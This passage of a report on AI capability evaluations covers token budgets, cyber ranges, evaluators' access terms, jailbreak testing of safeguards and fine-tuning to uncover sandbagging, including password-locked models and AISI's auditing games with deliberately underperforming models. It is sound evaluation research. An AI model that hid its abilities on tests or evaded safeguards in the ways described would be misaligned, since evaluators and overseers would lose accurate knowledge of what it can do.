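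The lowest point can also mislead when evaluators average over many tasks. Long runs on the hardest tasks add a lot of cost and few successes, so the curve for the whole set might start rising before the models solve any of AISI's late 8%. Evaluators also can't calculate a cost per success for tasks that no agent has solved, and those are the tasks where they most need to know whether to spend more.

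The cost of successful runs can show progress that success rates miss. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Even if two models solve the same tasks, more people can afford to misuse the one that solves them more cheaply.

### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI's mid-2026 study went beyond hacking to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI varied each model's token budget and plotted how performance changed. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two public sets of software tasks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, performance improved by about 22% with larger budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

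AISI also calculated how the token budget affects the 80% time horizon in hacking, which is the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For frontier models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million, so a 20-fold increase in budget lengthened it about 7-fold. AISI's power law suggests that the horizon would have grown at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only limit, so the models were probably limited by skill as well.

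The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. When AISI described its hacking suite earlier in the year, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI also wrote then that, without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate horizons. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted.

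The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, as AISI estimated in February, a 60% steeper trend would mean it doubled about every 2.9 months. This figure is only illustrative, because AISI's two estimates cover different periods. But an official who used the lower-budget trend to predict when a dangerous capability would arrive could be wrong by many months.

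On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark where models get no error message if their advice is wrong, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

The evidence on whether larger token budgets keep improving performance on software tasks is mixed. According to AISI, METR's results suggest that success may not keep rising at high token budgets on all software engineering tasks. On TerminalBench, however, AISI found that performance was still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. Successful agents used more tokens on METR tasks that take humans longer, but an agent that fails with 10 million tokens might still fail with 50 million. AISI also found that newer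 models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which a rising average can hide.

AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. This could provide the stopping rule missing from the summary of AISI's elicitation protocol, at least for tokens. It would work less well for a model whose progress pauses and then resumes at a much larger budget.

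### AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent attacks over many connected steps. On a range, an agent that can steal a password and search a server also has to realise that the password will open the server. Long runs therefore matter more on ranges than on most other tests.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, from August 2024 to February 2026, on AISI's first two ranges. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the other range is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and AISI saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Newer models also got further on the same budget. With 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed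 9.8. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 hours. On the industrial control system, the most recent models averaged fewer than two steps.

Raising an agent's token budget takes no technical skill. AISI judges elicitation by an attacker's resources, and a beginner who could never write a good scaffold can still pay for ten times as many tokens. An evaluator modelling an unskilled attacker therefore has a reason to keep the prompts simple, but much less reason to keep the budget small.

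Within months, models had completed both ranges. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Both ranges were fairly easy targets because each represented a small, undefended network and the agent started with access to the network.

AISI then built harder ranges, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports how long the runs took and what they cost:

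| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI would have recorded at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes as failures if it had stopped every run at $60, a limit high enough for the most expensive run in its experiment with 50 million tokens. With a 24-hour limit, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

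Extra testing time is harder for evaluators to get than extra tokens, and a short testing period limits the quality of elicitation on long tasks even if the token budget is unlimited. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. A run of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would take up nearly half of those four days. AISI could start many runs at once, but it would have little chance to study the failures, improve the scaffold and try again.

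### METR's rule: twice the cost of a person

In METR's 2024 protocol for testing autonomy, the budget instead depends on the task. The evaluator should give the agent computing worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the same work. When calculating the cost of computing, the evaluator assumes simple savings, such as reusing earlier calculations instead of reprocessing the same history at every turn.

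A security specialist at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for a 20-hour task such as The Last Ones, so METR's rule would require a budget of at least $4,000. That is more than 66 times the cost of AISI's most expensive 50-million-token run. In AISI's paper on the ranges, the expert's time is estimated at 14 hours instead of 20, which would lower the minimum to $2,800. Even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost only about $400.

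METR's figure is a spending limit, while AISI's is the amount agents actually spent. The difference between them is therefore smaller than it looks, because an agent that finishes early or gives up doesn't use its whole budget. But at $100 an hour, a $60 limit would satisfy METR's rule only for tasks of up to 18 minutes.

Tying the budget to wages removes most of the bias against long tasks. It also makes economic sense, since an attacker who could hire a person for much less than the agent costs would have little use for the agent. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can't find anyone willing to do the job, or who needs a hundred experts at a day's notice. The minimum budget also depends heavily on the wage chosen. At $25 an hour, it would be $1,000 for the same 20-hour task.

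The rule becomes expensive for long tasks. At the top level of METR's 2024 task suite, a typical task takes 128 hours, so one attempt would have a budget of at least $25,600. Ten attempts at each of 20 such tasks could cost $5.1 million if the agents used their full budgets. METR had planned to spend a few million dollars on the entire evaluation.

METR wrote this rule as an example for others, and it doesn't show the budget METR uses for its own runs today. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR doesn't have the capacity to test every public model, so some wait a while for a measurement and METR skips others.

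In their March study, AISI and Irregular called for evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget. Some organisations already did so, but not consistently. This matters when comparing AISI's results with those of METR, CAISI or Apollo, because a difference in budgets alone could give the same model very different scores. An evaluator's budget for each attempt is therefore more useful to readers than its annual income, which may go on staff, secure computers or new tasks.

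### Scaffolds and how agents use their budgets

A budget of 50 million tokens doesn't help an agent that loses its early findings or submits an answer after a tenth of the run. AISI and Irregular therefore needed compaction before they could test long runs properly. For its trend line, however, AISI uses a simple scaffold, and acknowledges that this lowers the scores further.

Evaluators also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. With 50 million tokens, an agent could make a single attempt or 20 attempts of 2.5 million each. If each short attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But if the task takes at least 30 million tokens, all 20 short attempts will fail. Two evaluators could therefore report the same total token use and reach opposite conclusions about the model.

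Many people use models through the developers' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer may have trained its model to work with these tools, so the model might do worse in an evaluator's scaffold than it does for ordinary customers. In February 2026, METR investigated this by measuring time horizons with Claude Code and Codex, as part of the scaffold work included in its *Progress Report* (2026).

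To measure how much the scaffold contributes, an evaluator has to change only the scaffold and keep the model and budget the same. AISI and Irregular instead compared different models with the same type of scaffold, so their results can't show how much a better scaffold would have added. If METR's scaffold and a commercial one performed equally well, that wouldn't prove that either was close to the best possible, since both might lack the same useful technique.

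### Longer tasks and METR's November update

As agents improve, evaluators run out of tasks that are hard enough. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but within weeks models were succeeding on almost everything in that one too.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR advises against taking the 12 hours literally. METR has few very long tasks, and it has often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is a larger difference than the sevenfold change AISI got by raising the token budget. With so few hard tasks left, giving the agent more tokens would do little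 to narrow the interval.

AISI's hacking suite has a similar problem. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its estimates for the best models depend on the six longest tasks, for which it has only a few human timings.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, covers public models and focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR still gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted and rates difficulty by how long people take. It has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended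 tasks in which success depends on judgement.

In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, some other abilities continued to improve exponentially. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can easily use reinforcement learning, training that rewards success, when a program can check the answer. This works well for code and mathematics but is harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

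The same difficulty affects measurement. A program can instantly check whether an agent has found a flag, so an evaluator who wants a more precise score can run the task another hundred times. If an expert has to read every answer, each attempt also takes up their time, and two experts may disagree about the result. Long tasks make this worse because they tend to produce more work to read.

A larger budget also seems less likely to raise the scores. If AISI's explanation of HealthBench is right, extra tokens help when an agent can find and correct its own mistakes. An agent designing an evaluation can test whether the code runs, but it can't easily test whether a METR researcher would find the results useful. Letting the agent ask a colleague about a draft, as a person new to the job would, might elicit more than another 50 million tokens would, but the score would no longer measure what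 the agent could do by itself.

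## Which versions of a model each evaluator can test, and for how long

Before a company releases a model, outside evaluators can test only the copies it gives them. The company decides whether those copies refuse dangerous requests, how much of the model's reasoning evaluators can read, and when testing has to end. Any of these terms can keep a model's score low, as a small token budget can.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. It draws on published accounts of evaluations and on research into methods that companies rarely or never let evaluators use. The paper notes that companies may give evaluators more access than the public record shows.

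### The version of the model

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send a model text and read its replies. The version they test still matters, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous prompts or answers. If a model answers 45 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses the other 40, its true score could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. If the company turns off the classifiers and supplies a version that doesn't refuse, the evaluator can score answers to all 100 questions.

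Refusals protect the public only until someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best jailbreak from the company's automated search barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability. When blocking was switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on the CyberGym benchmark with the jailbreak in its prompt and 83.6% without it. OpenAI then improved its safeguards until that jailbreak stopped working, but AISI found others. A test without safeguards is therefore a fair guide to what an attacker could do after finding a new jailbreak.

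Evaluators also benefit from seeing the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If an agent gives up on a task, its reasoning may show whether it misread the instructions, decided not to help or didn't know what to try next. METR's distinction between spurious and real failures depends on telling these apart, which may not be possible from the final message alone. Unequal access also makes models harder to compare. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4, so OpenAI advises caution about AISI's comparisons where they rely on reasoning.

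With grey-box access, evaluators can see some of the model's internal values or fine-tune it on their own data. These values can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a model has a 1% chance of giving the right one-word answer to a question, an evaluator who sees only the answers would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the right one. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could read off the 1% after asking once. This works less well for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning it has just written.

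White-box access lets evaluators read and change everything inside a model as it runs, so they can look for internal signs of sandbagging, which they can't see in its answers. These methods have worked best on models with public weights, which anyone can study this way, but usually only after release and often without the developer's help. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

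Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's internal structure, and an evaluator who works with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by using confidentiality agreements and giving access through an API, an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. That argument is stronger for log-probabilities and limited fine-tuning than for full white-box access, which could help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

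To test a model's safeguards, an evaluator needs the exact configuration that the company will release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that it took AISI's experts six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. This doesn't affect AISI's measurements of the model's hacking ability, but officials who wanted to know whether ordinary users could access that ability had to rely on OpenAI and the testers it had hired.

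AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards between them. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked on fixes for the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

### What the developer tells the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information a company can share: what it trained the model on, how it will deploy the model, how it tested the model, and what safeguards it has added. Some of this directly helps with elicitation. OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, which could save an evaluator days of trial and error. The company's own test scores also help, because evaluators have no public results for an unreleased model to check their set-up against.

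Companies vary widely in how much they share with evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This is reassuring, but it doesn't help an evaluator find out why an agent failed. For Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee.

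METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information like this, supplemented by its own tests. Its experience with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, helps explain why. METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. A small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported METR's view that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also relied partly on the developer's scores, because its own main measurement had proved unreliable.

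An evaluator may learn more from 212 benchmark scores than from two weeks of its own testing, but the company did the elicitation behind those scores. If Anthropic had used poor prompts or small budgets on some benchmarks, METR could also have underestimated the model. METR could ask about such problems in the questionnaire and the interview, but it would have to run the benchmarks itself to be sure.

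### The time allowed

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties under EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks in that time (METR 2026). AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

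In its early text on evaluations, AISI estimated how long different kinds of testing take:

| Kind of testing | What it includes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days to run, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack methods, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with trials on human participants | Several weeks |

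By these estimates, 10 business days are enough for some elicitation by hand but not for the most thorough testing, and four days are enough only for automated tests. AISI may work faster now than in 2024. Its staff also prepare as much as they can before they receive a model. They write and approve the experiments and draft the report of results, then settle the final prompts and settings once they have access. But choosing prompts and settings is a large part of elicitation, so a short testing period leaves less time for the work that most needs the actual model.

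Evaluators can gain time by starting with an earlier version. In 2024, AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which were available sooner and similar enough to the models companies would release. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. If Anthropic kept training the model after that date, the released version could have been more capable. An evaluator could check by repeating a few tasks on the final version, but AISI considered it an unsolved question how similar the two versions need to be.

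### Access levels and documented cases

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three levels of access. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box access to several versions, including one that doesn't refuse; raw chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, statements about the company's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
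| 2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Detailed test methods, deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 | Full view of the model's internals, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers | Full internal test reports, detailed contents of the training data, scaffold design | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

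They consider the first level the minimum that the EU code requires and the second "clearly within reach" for leading companies, although they accept that others may read the code differently. More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator who can see log-probabilities needs fewer repeated runs and can finish sooner. But an evaluator with only three days may not have time to read a long internal report, and information about a model can't replace access to its internals.

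The terms of actual tests vary widely. An empty cell here is no evidence that the evaluator lacked that kind of access.

| Evaluator and model | Version and safeguards | Chain of thought | Time | Information from the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final version, and one without safeguards | Raw | | Codex set-up guide, questionnaire answers | METR |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview | Early version | | A limited period in March 2026 | | METR |
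| METR, Claude Mythos 5 | | | | A small amount about capabilities | METR |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | | Visible | 10 business days | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers, interview | METR |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 10 business days | | METR |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Early snapshot | | | Questionnaire answers, interview | METR |
| AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | More than one version, before any general release | | | | Transformer; AISI |
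| AISI, GPT-5.5 | Safeguards tested, but final configuration not verified | | | | Transformer |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Early access, with several rounds of safeguard testing | Full | | Policy wording, live classifier labels, the safety monitor's reasoning | OpenAI |
| AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | | 4 days | | AISI |
| Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared with older models and pre-release versions | | | | OpenAI |
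| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | Two pre-release versions and one without safeguards, biology filters off | | | | OpenAI |
| AISI and Apollo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | | Less than a week | | Charnock and colleagues |
| AISI and CAISI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | Several versions of the classifiers | | | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, content policy, classifier scores | Charnock and colleagues |

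None of these cases documents everything in the first level. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol comes close on the model itself, but METR doesn't say how many days it had. Every test of known length lasted at most half of the code's 20 business days.

Longer tests are possible: four private organisations spent more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI fixed what they found as they went along, so a long test was immediately useful to it. A capability evaluation is less useful to a company in this way, and a high score may give it a reason to delay the release.

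### METR's access inside companies

METR has also negotiated access that isn't tied to the release of a particular model. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. They also shared unpublished information, such as how they used AI agents internally, and METR heard privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents.

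This kind of access is suited to testing for dangers that can arise before release. Employees may use a model for months before the public can, and during that time it could speed up AI research or act without permission on the company's computers. A test in the last two weeks before release would come too late to warn anyone. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for such risks than assessments of one model at a time.

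The arrangement grew out of smaller exchanges with Anthropic. In a 2025 pilot, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal review.

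METR's second exercise, at Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

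Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its August 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). During the same months, METR was testing Mythos 5.2 through an API. In its summary of that test, METR refers readers who want a broader understanding to the longer assessment, because METR had much more internal information when preparing that assessment.

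In return for this access, METR accepted limits on what it could publish. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Those conclusions rest on more evidence than a two-week test could provide, but outsiders can check less of that evidence.

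The shorter tests also had conditions. METR drafted its summaries on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 under agreements that let Anthropic review and edit the text, and METR approved the final wording. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

### Government and independent testers

In 2024, AISI said evaluators need companies to give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, who know which elicitation techniques work on the model. It wanted its tests protected too, for example by a guarantee that companies wouldn't log them. A developer with a record of AISI's questions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

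Governments got access to unreleased models early on. AISI and the US institute signed a memorandum of understanding and began joint testing in 2024, and that December they published a pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1. METR also tested o1, in partnership with OpenAI. Transformer reports that two years later Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to US organisations and AISI, which worried central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere. AISI had better access than other foreign governments, but METR had also tested an early version of the model.

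The best evidence that governments get deeper access comes from safeguard testing. By January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had given both AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details an attacker would not have. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of the model that checks conversations for dangerous content, and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. But the four private organisations that tested the same safeguards could see both too. The only extra item OpenAI mentions for AISI is the exact wording of its policies.

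Companies may favour a government tester for security reasons. AISI follows government procedures for commercially sensitive information, restricts access to named staff and uses code names for the companies and the tests. But it hasn't always received better access than other evaluators. AISI had no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did, and METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, with much more access than OpenAI describes giving AISI for GPT-5.6 Sol.

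It is harder to tell which versions CAISI tested, and for how long. Its access to classifiers doesn't show which versions it used to measure capabilities. OpenAI's card on GPT-5.6 includes sections on tests by AISI, Apollo, Irregular, METR and SecureBio, but it may not cover everyone who tested the model. Similarly, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design only as examples of external testers. A government institute can also brief officials without publishing anything.

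Apollo probably read at least some of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, because it counted how often the model stated that it was being tested. In its account of the testing, OpenAI doesn't say whether Apollo had the raw reasoning or a summary, or how long the testing lasted.

The same gaps make some of AISI's results hard to interpret. In its account of AISI's hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI mentions "early access" but not whether the safeguards were off or how many days AISI had. The model scored 95% on AISI's expert-level tasks, so refusals can't have lowered its score much. But it never completed Doing Life, a simulated network attack with 23 steps, although it reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts. Without knowing which version AISI used, a reader can't tell whether the model lacked the skill to finish or whether its safeguards interfered.

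## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden ability

Even a copy of a model that doesn't refuse requests can still underperform by giving a plausible wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. A better prompt might fix this, but the evaluator would have to find it without knowing what to look for. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead, so the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model underperforms.

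In the simplest form of fine-tuning, a training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make a correct answer more likely. If the model already has the ability but something in its earlier training steers it towards worse answers, a small adjustment may be enough to correct this. A model without the ability has to learn it, which usually takes many more examples. A large jump in the score after one or two examples therefore suggests that the model already had the ability.

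### Models that perform only when given a password

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. A model's score with the password shows its true ability.

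They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not give it a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains less information to learn from and is easier to memorise.

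The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker, error-prone model outperformed that model but stayed below their own true ability, however many examples they had. When good examples weren't available but the researchers could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance, provided the model was first trained on examples that weren't too poor.

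Training the models on one kind of problem also unlocked their abilities on other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. This would be very useful to an evaluator who can't write a good example of the dangerous task. But the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and later work found that the effect doesn't always occur.

Other researchers have since built models that are harder to unlock. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used both ordinary password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that leaving out the password changes a circuit-broken model's internal processing as well as its answers. This should make the hidden ability harder to recover.

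*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no training. Researchers changed a few internal values while a model was running and recovered as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did, but they list circuit-breaking as an open problem. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which is harder for an outside evaluator to get than permission to fine-tune through an API.

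### AISI's auditing games

An evaluator testing a real model has no password to check against and doesn't know whether anything is hidden. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI recreated this situation in a contest between two teams of three or four people (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It spent up to 160 person-hours on a first phase without training the models, and up to 80 on a second phase in which it could fine-tune them.

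In the first phase, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the harmless models was a small model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model that large, so the model's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

With fine-tuning, the blue team got two right. It would have got three by calling every model harmless. But the score hides how differently the methods performed:

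| Method | Result on the sandbagging models | Result on harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak on hacking | Gains often as large as Cedar's |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal values | Correct on Cedar, no use on Oak | False alarms, some set off by double negatives |
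| Fine-tuning on one example from the same test | Full recovery of both, though the team tried Oak's hacking test only after the game | Some gains |
| Fine-tuning on an example from another test | Large gains for Cedar, almost none for Oak | Some gains |
| Fine-tuning to stop refusals | No gain | No gain |
| Adding random noise to the weights, tried after the game | Small, inconsistent gains | Not a reliable way to tell sandbagging from ordinary weak elicitation |

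Oak is the most worrying case for an evaluator because fine-tuning on the wrong task made the blue team less accurate. In the first phase, the team correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging. In the second, the team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking example, so it used examples of programming and general reasoning instead. Oak's hacking score didn't improve, and the team's confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. When a model underperforms selectively, evaluators therefore can't rely on Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that training on one task unlocks others.

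After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example, and its score rose by about 35 points. Unlocking Oak with the password raised its score by only 13 points, so the size of a gain from training doesn't show how much ability a model was hiding. Training may also have improved Oak's use of the tools, or corrected habits that held it back even when unlocked.

Training also improved harmless models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single example, which was enough to count as sandbagging under the game's rules. Almost every model learned to play noughts and crosses nearly perfectly, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy a winning game. The blue team trained each model for many rounds and kept the round with the highest test score, which is a form of tuning on the evaluation set and probably exaggerated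 some gains.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. For now, they advise developers to fine-tune models on examples from the test task whether or not they suspect sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network can use the higher score after fine-tuning without knowing why the first score was low. But a developer would still want to know why, since a model that deliberately hides abilities may be dangerous in ways that a hacking test doesn't measure.

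The study was small. It used ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team. Both final sandbagging models came from the same version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A model that sandbags to protect a goal may also be harder to unlock than a password-locked model, because it could perform well during training and go back to underperforming elsewhere.

### What the evaluators' policies require

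METR has the clearest policy. In its 2024 protocol, it tells evaluators to work on fine-tuning as well as on prompts and scaffolds. The protocol covers the case where an attacker steals a model's weights and fine-tunes it to carry out harmful tasks. METR also wants companies considering releasing a model's weights to account for what others might add by fine-tuning it.

AISI's position on fine-tuning has varied between documents. In 2024, it listed fine-tuning among its methods and asked companies to provide it through an API. AISI also says evaluators should retest a released model when it gets a new fine-tuning API, since customers could use the API to bring out new abilities. But none of the techniques AISI listed when it published its elicitation protocol in 2025 changes the model's weights. The list is only a set of examples, so AISI may still fine-tune models when it can. But a team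 could use every technique on the list without testing for the kind of hidden ability that AISI's own researchers studied later that year.

The International Network discusses prompts, reasoning effort and other settings in its elicitation guidance, but not fine-tuning. The omission is understandable because the guidance is for new evaluators running ready-made tests, many of whom will only have access to a model through a public API. CAISI's expectations are harder to determine because NIST described the scope of its draft guidance in the announcement but did not list elicitation techniques.

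### Who has fine-tuned closed models

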